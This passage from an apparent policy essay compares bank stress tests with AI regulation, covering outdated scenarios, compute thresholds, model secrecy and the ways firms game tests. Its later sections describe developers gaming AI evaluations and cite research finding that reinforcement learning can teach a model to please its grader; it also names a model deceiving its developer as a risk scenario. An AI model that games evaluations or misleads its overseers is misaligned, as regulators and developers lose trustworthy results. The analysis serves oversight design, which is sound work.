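The government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on September 6, 2008, so OFHEO's model would have produced a warning in the same quarter that they collapsed.

The house prices in OFHEO's scenario made matters worse. They rose by 2 percent over the first ten quarters and then fell by 11 percent from their peak, whereas in the real slump they fell by 18 percent. Using the real price path and the best model, Frame and colleagues get a warning in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. They criticise the scenario's early rise in prices, because new loans are most likely to default in their first few years. But they don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee an unprecedented fall, since a test severe enough to rule out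 any failure could cost more than it saves.

The test also covered only loans already on the companies' books. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so even the improved test, run two years before the slump, would have implied that the companies could survive it with no capital. Government auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. A regulator who tested an AI developer only on the models it already runs would repeat this mistake, since most of next year's danger may come from models the developer hasn't trained yet.

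In all 24 quarters the rule was in force, both companies reported far more capital than the test required, although a correction to Fannie Mae's accounts later showed that it had only just met the requirement in 2003. The Treasury later spent $187.5 billion rescuing the two companies.

OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required it to take public comment and to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results, so any substantial change meant a long public procedure. Its budget also depended on Congress, where the two companies had powerful supporters. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial budget for 2005 came with a condition that its director be replaced.

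An earlier warning would also have had drawbacks, because the companies would have had to raise a great deal of capital quickly or cut back on mortgages, perhaps deepening the slump. The longer a regulator delays an update, the larger the correction becomes, which strengthens the case for delaying again.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when there was no recession. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of its new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

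In the severe scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), unemployment rose to 10 percent, short-term interest rates stayed near zero, and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from about 1.5 percent to 0.75. The actual yield had risen to 4 percent by October 2022. A ten-year bond bought at a yield of 1.5 percent gains about 7 percent in value if yields fall to 0.75 and loses about 20 percent if they rise to 4. The severe scenario would therefore have made a bank with many such bonds look healthier. Rates rose in the baseline scenario, which described the expected course of events, so it was a better guide to the danger of rising rates than the severe scenario.

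Apart from 2013 and 2015, the Fed had tested almost nothing but recessions with falling inflation and short-term rates, as CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) points out. Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, traces this to the Fed's own policy of prescribing deep recessions, which have usually come with low inflation and falling rates. The Fed's choice of severity had therefore largely determined which kind of risk it tested.

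The Federal Reserve had never stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank. The 2022 test covered 34 large banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Federal Reserve Issues 2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022). A month before the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) named the 23 banks in that year's test, and Silicon Valley Bank was not among them. The bank had crossed the $100 billion size threshold in June 2021, but a long transition period delayed its first test until 2024. Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, was exempt from most of the rules for large banks because it had no holding company.

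A better scenario might not have been enough even if the Fed had tested the bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) explains that both banks had opted out of counting unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital. Rising rates could therefore have reduced the value of those bonds without lowering the capital ratio that the test measures. The immediate cause of failure was a run by depositors, which a capital test doesn't capture well.

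Fed analysts had studied what rising rates would do to bonds and deposits, and a mid-February 2023 briefing to the board named Silicon Valley Bank as an example of a large firm with significant risks. Neither the research nor the briefing changed the scenario or the list of banks tested.

An AI regulator could easily focus on the wrong risk and test developers too late. Anyone writing scenarios in late 2026 will naturally think of hacking, and may still be focused on it when the trouble comes from trading agents or from models that mislead their own developers. If the regulator also gave fast-growing developers two years to prepare for their first test, the best models could by then handle tasks 64 times as long, assuming the current pace of progress continues.

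### Waiting for better models

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 rather than update them using its upcoming stress test (Federal Reserve, 2026). In 2027 it could calculate new buffers with models that reflected public comments. Bowman said that waiting would give the Fed a chance "to correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models".

In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that the extension froze the buffers at "outdated levels". Barr wanted the Fed to follow its normal practice and use the 2026 test, which would reflect the banks' latest risks. Barr blamed the comment process for the delay.

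The old buffers weaken Bowman's reason, because they came from earlier versions of the models that had not been through public comment either. The banks therefore kept requirements based on uncorrected models and older data. An out-of-date requirement can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' capital fell by less in the June test than in any since the 2020 reform, so a new buffer might well have been lower for some banks.

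Revision was already slow before the Fed agreed to consult the public. Barr mentions that the Fed phased in any important model change over two years. In September it allowed 60 days for comments on one model, which projects banks' noninterest income, 鲍 reports. In 60 days the length of task that AI can handle grows by about 40 percent at the current pace and doubles at the faster pace. Barr also expects the comments to be one-sided, because banks will object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about losses that the models underestimate.

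Still, outsiders do find mistakes. Other researchers discovered how the data from Uzbekistan had affected the central banks' climate scenarios. An AI regulator could get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by publishing a scenario on the day it takes effect and correcting it afterwards, at least where a firm can undo its response.

### Eighteen months of progress

Suppose an AI regulator drafts a scenario six months before it takes effect and then keeps it for a year.

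| Time since drafting | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, when the scenario takes effect | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 18 months, when it ends | 23-fold | 512-fold |

This timetable is quicker than the Fed's. The Fed proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and normally announces the resulting requirements in the third quarter, nine to eleven months after the draft. If those requirements then last a year, the scenario is 21 to 23 months old when they expire, long enough for 38- to 54-fold growth at a four-month doubling time. Forecasts can change even faster, as they did between August and November 2026.

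A scenario about a projected capability starts out ahead of the real models, so growth alone doesn't make it useless. It stops being useful when firms no longer have time to prepare before reality catches up. If the scenario describes models that can handle tasks K times as long as today's, firms need L months to prepare and task length doubles every d months, its useful life in months after drafting is

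S = d × log₂(K) − L

A scenario set 64-fold ahead is six doublings ahead. If firms need six months of lead time and capabilities double every four months, the scenario is useful for 4 × 6 − 6 = 18 months, exactly as long as the regulator needs. If capabilities double every two months, it is useful for only six months, so it goes out of date on the day it takes effect.

To last the full 18 months at the faster pace, the scenario would have to be set 4,096-fold ahead, and hardly anyone could say what a model that far ahead would do. The regulator would do much better to draft the scenario in two months and keep it for six, because it would then need to be set only 128-fold ahead.

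### Compute thresholds

AI rules already include thresholds for training computation that go out of date in this way. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model.

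A fixed threshold like this goes out of date in two ways. Suppose that each year the largest training runs use four times as much compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third. If a leading model starts exactly at the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, its successor two years later uses 16 times that amount, and companies well behind the leaders have crossed the threshold too. By then, a developer can also match the original model's abilities with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations, a ninth of the threshold, and fall outside the rule.

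Lawmakers should raise the threshold if they want to cover only the leading companies, and lower it if they want to cover every model as dangerous as the ones that worried them in 2024. No single number can do both, which is one reason the EU also lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

### Keeping a scenario current

| Remedy | What it helps with most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
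| Expiry date | Scenarios that everyone has forgotten | Firms face changing demands, or a gap if the replacement is late |
| Revision after a set event | Sudden changes in a known risk | False alarms |
| Definition relative to the leading models | Old numbers | A target that never stands still |
| Delegated updating | Old numbers and old transmission models | Less control by elected legislators |
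| A standing set of scenarios | Attention to the wrong risk | More work for firms and the regulator |

An expiry date forces a review of the scenario, but the law must also specify what happens if no replacement is ready. If the duty lapses, companies gain from delaying the replacement, and if the old scenario stays in force, anyone who prefers its numbers gains from the delay. The regulator could avoid both problems by updating the numbers by formula in the meantime, for example by multiplying the assumed task length by its measured growth since the draft.

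Frequent revisions must also not disrupt long projects. A developer can't restart an eighteen-month security project every six months. The regulator could revise the attackers and dates often, but change the building's specification only if the building would be useless under the new scenario.

A transmission model's own prediction errors are probably the best trigger for revising it. Anyone who had compared OFHEO's predicted defaults with the actual ones every quarter would have seen a large and growing gap in 2007. An AI regulator could likewise compare predicted and actual hours of disruption, using drills where there had been no attacks. Triggers based on the speed of progress are less reliable. METR's error range for the doubling time is so wide that a trigger set at 110 days could go off when the speed had not changed.

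A scenario defined relative to current conditions moves with them automatically, but it can go wrong when those conditions are unusual. The 1992 law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for example, included a rising-rate scenario in which the ten-year yield could go no higher than 175 percent of its recent average. Applied to the 1.5 percent yield of late 2021, that cap would have allowed a rise to only 2.6 percent, but the yield later reached 4 percent.

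An AI scenario could assume a system that handles tasks ten times as long as the best public model can. But developers decide which models to make public, so a company could make the scenario milder for everyone by withholding its best model.

Delegated updating lets an agency change the details without a new law. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's technology department will review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European method should be faster, though it gives officials a lot of power over which companies the law covers.

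A regulator needs the power to revise its scenarios and some protection when it does. OFHEO could revise its own rule and made technical amendments in December 2006, but it left the default model unchanged. An AI regulator might be just as timid if it had to ask for its budget every year from politicians whom developers were lobbying.

A standing set of scenarios is the best protection against focusing on the wrong risk. The Federal Reserve (2024) ran four exploratory exercises alongside its usual stress test. Two combined rising interest rates with a sudden increase in what banks paid for deposits, and the other two had five large hedge funds fail. The first two most closely resembled Silicon Valley Bank's troubles, but the Fed ran them a year after the bank failed.

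Barr thinks a fairly small number of scenarios could cover most of what threatens banks, because banks have only so many business models and ways to lose money. This is less certain for AI, but five scenarios would be much better than one: very fast progress, a stolen model, an open model used by criminals, the failure of a shared supplier, and a model that deceives its developer.

Running all five scenarios every year would take a lot of staff time. If firms ran two a year, each scenario would be run only once every two and a half years, and its numbers would be badly out of date unless the regulator updated them before each run. The regulator could also add a sixth scenario for the danger its analysts thought the other five neglected most. The Fed's analysts would have benefited from this option in 2022.

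## How regulated firms can game a scenario

Even an up-to-date scenario is of little use if firms can pass it without becoming safer. In the late 2010s, some American banks bought macro hedges, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. Barr says the hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

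Suppose a bank pays $20 million for a three-month contract that pays $2 billion if share prices halve. Shares fall by 58 percent in the 2026 scenario, so the bank's projected losses drop by $2 billion. A real slump might take a year to get that bad. The bank would have to keep renewing the contract as its price rose sharply, and would probably stop renewing before it paid anything. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

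Gaming means improving a test result without a matching improvement in safety. The test is meant to encourage honest adaptation, such as a bank lending less to people with poor credit, which improves its result and also reduces its losses in most real recessions.

Because a regulator can't see a bank's motives, it can ask whether the improvement would also appear in an equally severe scenario that the bank had not expected. Lending less to risky borrowers would probably help there too, while the three-month contract would help only if shares crashed when the bank expected them to.

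Firms can game a test in at least five ways:

| Form of gaming | Bank in a capital test | AI developer | Firm exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the business to the known test | Buys assets whose risk the Fed's model underestimates | Trains its model on tasks like the regulator's | Protects only the service that the scenario attacks |
| Tidying the books on the test date | Holds a hedge for a few weeks | Submits a weaker version than its own staff use | Clears its backlog of repairs just before a drill |
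| Optimistic in-house modelling | Softens its model of loan losses | Makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities | Assumes that suppliers will fix software in a day |
| Influence over the scenario | Objects to every assumption that raises its requirement | Lobbies for a higher capability threshold | Lobbies for less capable attackers |
| Control of the evidence | Supplies figures that nobody can check | Decides which models and records outsiders see | Leaves failed drills out of its report |

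The macro hedges combined the first two forms, because they matched the known scenario and the banks needed them only for the test.

### How predictable the American test became

A firm can fit its business to a test only if it knows roughly what the test will be. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared the Fed's projections for the 18 banks that took part every year from 2012 to 2014. The projected dollar losses for each bank and loan type in 2013 had a correlation of 0.99 with those in 2014.

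Much of that reflects size, since Bank of America will lose more than American Express in almost any recession. Loss rates, which divide losses by the amount lent, are a fairer measure. Their correlation was 0.74, or 0.90 without one extreme figure for Goldman Sachs, and both correlations were higher than a year earlier.

In 2014 the Fed published results for two stress scenarios. Each consisted of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so they could have differed in many ways. Yet the second scenario added almost nothing to the results except a multiplier. For the average bank, a straight-line fit to its loss rates in one scenario explained 96 percent of the variation in its loss rates in the other. Bank of America's losses were a little over 25 percent worse in the harsher scenario for all seven types of loan.

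Investors don't seem to have learned much from the 2014 results either. Glasserman and Tangirala found no significant relationship between a bank's projected loss rate and the unexpected move in its share price after the Fed announced the results. The share price moves are hard to interpret, however, because the Fed announced other decisions at the same time, including its rejection of Citigroup's capital plan.

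These predictable results don't prove that banks were gaming the test. If a bank keeps the same loans and the Fed keeps prescribing similar recessions, the results should be similar. But predictability makes gaming easier. Glasserman and Tangirala worried that banks would optimise for one test and create new risks that are harder to detect.

The debate has continued as banks have kept passing. A Systemic Risk Centre (2026) article considers whether banks have become very safe or the tests have stopped giving credible information, and argues for the second explanation. That's possible, but a high pass rate alone doesn't prove it, since banks that had adapted honestly would pass too.

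### European banks and their own models

In the European Union's test, the supervisor writes the scenario but each bank uses its own models to estimate its losses, which gives it an opportunity to understate those losses. Banks don't have that opportunity in the United States, where the Fed runs the models. EU supervisors challenge the banks' estimates and compare them with results from their own model.

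Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, looked for signs that banks had changed their models to lower their projected losses. From the published results of the 2014 and 2016 stress tests, they estimated how each bank's projected loan losses depended on growth, inflation and unemployment in more than 20 countries. They could then run the 2016 scenario through each bank's estimated 2014 model to see what losses the bank would have reported if it had kept that model.

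Total loan losses would have been about 28 percent higher. For the ten banks that gained most from changing their models, the reduction averaged 15 percent of their capital. At a bank with a capital ratio of 13 percent, that is nearly 2 percentage points, more than the fall the Fed projected for American banks in 2026.

The changes also look suspicious because models became most lenient at the banks that would have suffered most from the new scenario. This pattern remained after Niepmann and Stebunovs adjusted for changes in loan risk, although their measure of risk depends partly on banks' own models. Some of the pattern could also be a statistical artifact. If they overestimated how sensitive a bank's 2014 model was, that bank would appear both to face a large increase in losses and to have softened its model.

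Investors' reaction is harder to explain away. Share prices rose more at banks whose models had become more optimistic, but so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default. If investors had believed the banks were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. They seem to have expected lower capital requirements and bigger payouts to shareholders.

These banks softened their models even though the 2016 test had no pass mark, apparently because supervisors used the results to help set the next year's requirements. The banks with the more accurate models in 2014 changed them most, perhaps because supervisors were busy with weaker banks.

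The 2023 case study that drew lessons for AI from bank stress tests concluded that banks had not gamed the tests substantially. That may have been true of the United States up to then, although the macro hedges show that some banks tried, but it is hard to reconcile with the European results. Successful gaming also tends to stay hidden, so a shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that gaming is rare. If secrecy limited gaming at the Fed, there is no reason to expect the same restraint once the Fed's models are public.

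### Whether to keep the model secret

Before 2019 the Fed described its models only broadly. That year it began publishing some equations and key variables and showing how the models treated hypothetical loans, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Tarullo had warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks wherever the test measured them badly.

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse the choice mathematically. In their main example, a bank can buy a safe asset that always pays $1 or a risky one that pays $2 in normal times and less than $1 in a crisis. If the bank runs short of money in a crisis, society suffers an additional loss that the bank ignores. Suppose that a crisis has a 20 percent chance and the additional loss is $3.50. Here are two possible risky assets:

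| | Weak asset | Sound asset |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in a crisis | 20 cents | 60 cents |
| Bank's expected gain over the safe asset | 64 cents | 72 cents |
| Society's expected gain over the safe asset | −6 cents | 2 cents |

The bank wants to buy either asset, but society benefits only from the sound one. The bank knows which it has found. The regulator uses a model to roughly estimate what the asset would pay in a crisis, and fails the bank if the estimate is below a pass mark. A bank that fails the test has to swap the asset for the safe asset and bears a cost of, say, 70 cents.

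If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank buys the weak asset whenever the estimate is high enough and avoids the sound asset whenever the estimate is too low.

If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider how likely each asset is to pass. Suppose the weak asset would pass 20 percent of the time. Buying it would lose an average of 43 cents (0.2 × 64 − 0.8 × 70), so the bank doesn't buy it. But if the sound asset would pass only 45 percent of the time, buying it would lose an average of 6 cents, and the bank avoids a useful investment for fear of the test.

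The regulator can fix this by lowering the pass mark. The sound asset might then pass 60 percent of the time and the weak one 35 percent. Buying the sound asset would gain the bank 15 cents on average, while buying the weak one would still lose it 23 cents. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, secrecy is always better than full disclosure.

Partial disclosure can do better still. If the regulator reveals only whether its estimate is above or below a certain level, it discourages the bank from buying assets that will probably fail. Leitner and Williams (2023) say this may be best when banks have a large appetite for risk, or when a shortage of capital does little damage. Full disclosure is better than secrecy if banks differ greatly and the regulator must use the same pass mark for all of them.

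The theory takes the quality of the regulator's model as given, so it leaves out the best argument for disclosure, which is that outsiders who can read a model may find its mistakes, as they did with the climate data from Uzbekistan. The theory also assumes that the regulator sees the bank's investment correctly. Zhao, in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, studies regulators who must rely on reports that a bank may have manipulated. An AI regulator would often be in that position, because most of the evidence about an AI model belongs to its developer.

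### The fight over the Fed's models

Hintze (2026) recounts that the biggest American banks had wanted more disclosure for years, and that Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, supported them. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. Trade groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs still sued it that month. They complained that opaque models produced volatile capital requirements, and wanted the Fed to publish drafts of its models and scenarios. Bowman regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted by FindKnowDo.

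On October 24, 2025, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing its stress test models (GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*). *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), describes the plan. The Fed would publish every model's equations, variables and coefficients, and take comments on any material change before using it. A change would count as material if it moved one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1. Each October the Fed would release draft scenarios for at least 30 days of comment, and finalize them by mid-February.

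Bowman's case was mainly about due process. Capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", she said in a statement that appears in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025). In a separate statement of support, the Federal Reserve (2025) added that disclosure would increase confidence in the test's fairness and that public feedback would help it improve its models and scenarios. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, said the test had never faced the rigorous checking that comes with disclosure. The Fed's staff also thought that disclosure would help banks plan and help investors judge a bank's risks.

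These are good arguments when the test sets a legal requirement. A bank that has to hold another $5 billion because of an equation should be able to check whether the equation is wrong.

*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) lists ten objections from Barr, who cast the dissenting vote. He expected banks to buy riskier assets where the Fed's models underestimated the risk, and to use temporary hedges and window dressing. If they all favoured the same assets, the test could create a new systemic risk. He also expected banks to spend less on analysing their own risks and keep less capital above the minimum. He added that the Fed could not take the published models back if disclosure turned out badly.

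Barr pointed out that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not try to measure its effect on capital. The staff memo mentions a similar danger, that risks might build up wherever the test was lenient while the Fed consulted on a correction.

The two sides also gave very different figures for what the new models would do to capital. Barr said they would make projected capital ratios about 1 percentage point higher, equivalent to $115 billion. Aiken and colleagues expected capital requirements to stay essentially unchanged. Their estimates, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 tests, explain most of the difference:

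| Part of the test | Change in the projected fall in banks' capital ratio |
|---|---|
| Loan losses | −0.4 points |
| Trading losses | −0.2 |
| Operational losses, such as fraud and lawsuits | −0.5 |
| Losses on securities | +0.1 |
| Revenue | +0.7 |
| Total | −0.3 |

Barr counted the first three rows, which add up to 1.1 points. The staff counted all five and, after allowing for the minimum buffer, dividends and a milder market shock, estimated that requirements would fall by 0.23 points on average.

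Both calculations are reasonable, so the disagreement is about whether the revenue row will last. Barr doubted it would, because the new revenue model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses. Banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. Niepmann and Stebunovs found this weakness in Europe. The Fed had largely avoided it by running its own models.

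The staff's plan did include one useful defence against gaming. It moved the date of the balance sheets used in the test from December 31 to September 30, about two weeks before the Fed would publish the draft scenarios. A bank could therefore no longer rearrange its books after reading that year's scenario. It could still rearrange them to suit the published models and the Fed's permanent guides, under which unemployment always rises to at least 10 percent.

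The board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, again by 6–1 with Barr opposed. The main terms are yearly comments on scenarios and material model changes, a second market shock for trading banks, and two-year averaging of results. 鲍 reports that the averaging starts in 2028 so that it will include only models that reflect public comments. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions came out of the comments on the proposal.

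The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the rules and said they would make the test more accurate. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the test is increasingly hollow and that the Fed should use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, rather than to set capital requirements. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already objected to the reforms in 2025, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," according to Banking Dive.

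It is too early to know whether Barr is right about gaming. The two market shocks should make gaming somewhat harder for trading banks. For most other banks, the Fed has given up much of the surprise in its test in exchange for better-checked models. That trade may be tolerable with banks, but it would be worse with AI developers, because no other binding minimum applies to them.

### How a developer could do it

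Suppose a regulator publishes 200 dangerous requests that a model must refuse. A developer could train the model to refuse all 200 while it still answers many similar requests that are worded differently. The regulator wants developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so this training is gaming only if the model still answers dangerous requests it has never seen.

The draft scenario for a developer has the same problem. It requires the developer to detect at least 18 of 20 secret changes to its training code. If the outside team reused last year's 20 changes, the developer could pass with a detector that recognised only those.

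A developer may also produce a misleading result unintentionally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, can teach the model to please its grader rather than its users or developers.

A company can make its results look better by choosing which version of a model to test. It might submit the model without the tools its own researchers give it, or test it a month before the final round of training. Every statement in its report could then be true, even though the report describes a model that hardly anyone uses.

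Weak efforts to draw out a model's abilities are probably the hardest form of gaming to detect. A company that wants a low score on a hacking test can give the job to two engineers for a fortnight and stop when they run out of time, without falsifying anything. Someone determined to make the model succeed might spend three months on it. In 2024, Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had left out basic techniques. This looks like an honest mistake, but a deliberate omission would have looked much the same from outside.

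Developers often write the capability thresholds themselves, so they have no need to lobby over them. Where legislators or regulators write them, companies will object to thresholds that catch their own models and keep quiet about thresholds that miss dangerous models, as Barr expects of banks. Competition might partly correct this, because a developer with strong safeguards could gain from strict rules that delay its rivals, although it would presumably argue for the safeguards it already has.

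Developers also control far more of the evidence than banks do. The Fed receives detailed data on banks' loans, and investors assess banks independently every day. Much of what outsiders know about an unreleased model comes from the company that built it. Even METR's review of Anthropic's July risk report relied on Anthropic's own account.

### Making it harder

A regulator can publish the general scenario and keep the exact variants secret. Suppose it has written ten variants and a company has prepared properly for only three. If the regulator picks two at random, the chance that the company has prepared for both is about 7 percent (3/10 × 2/9).

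The regulator can also use secret variants to measure gaming. If a model handles 95 of 100 published tasks safely but only 70 of 100 equally difficult secret ones, the company has probably fitted it to the published tasks. The regulator would need to check that the two sets are equally difficult, perhaps by testing models whose developers had seen neither.

Test questions don't stay secret for long, because a developer that runs the test on its own computers can usually read them. The regulator would have to write new variants each time. It could publish the old ones afterwards, as exam boards do with past papers, so that outsiders can find mistakes and a company that failed has something specific to appeal against. A court might also accept this more readily than permanent secrecy.

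Using several scenarios helps only if they describe different kinds of events. The Fed's two 2014 scenarios show how little a regulator gains from testing the same event at two levels of severity. It would be much harder for a developer to game both a scenario about fast progress and one about a stolen model than to game two scenarios about fast progress.

Random timing works well against window dressing. The bank in the first example pays $20 million for a three-month contract. Suppose the resulting cut in its capital requirement is worth $60 million a year. If the bank knows the test date, it gains $40 million. If the date could fall at any time in the year, the bank needs four contracts, which cost $80 million, and it loses $20 million. The Fed's 2025 proposal uses this principle for the market shock, since the Fed could pick any date in a twelve-month period that was already over when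 it published the draft scenario.

An AI regulator could fairly easily choose a past date and test the model version a developer was using on that day. Developers would have to keep every version that their staff or customers used, with a digital fingerprint to show that nobody had altered it. Surprise drills at a bank are riskier because they could cause a real outage, so a regulator might announce the month but not the day.

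To deter misreporting, a penalty has to account for the chance that a false report goes undetected. If a company gains G from a false report and has a probability q of being caught, the penalty must exceed G/q to make lying unprofitable on average. With a gain of $60 million and a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $600 million. At the same odds, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, would deter a single false report only if the company gained less than $100,000 from it.

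Large penalties suit clear deception, such as hiding a failed test or submitting the wrong version. They are less suitable for optimism, because a court can't easily decide how hard a company should have tried. Large fines might also lead companies to write down as little as possible. Assuming the worst about whatever a developer doesn't disclose, as Mehta suggests, would at least discourage developers from withholding information.

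To counter weak testing and optimistic models, a regulator needs outside testers with enough access to repeat the company's work and improve on it. It could pay them a bonus for each dangerous ability the company missed, if a second team could reproduce the finding. The testers should also examine companies with good reputations, since the European banks that softened their models most had started with better models.

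The regulator could also use Niepmann and Stebunovs's method and require each firm to run the new scenario through last year's model as well as this year's. If a bank's expected losses from an AI attack were $100 million with the new model and $128 million with the old one, the bank would have to justify the difference. A developer could likewise repeat last year's tests alongside any new ones.

None of these measures stops firms from lobbying for a milder scenario. If the regulator takes public comments, it could pay a small independent team to argue in every round that the scenario is too mild, because there may be no one else with both the money and the motive to do it.
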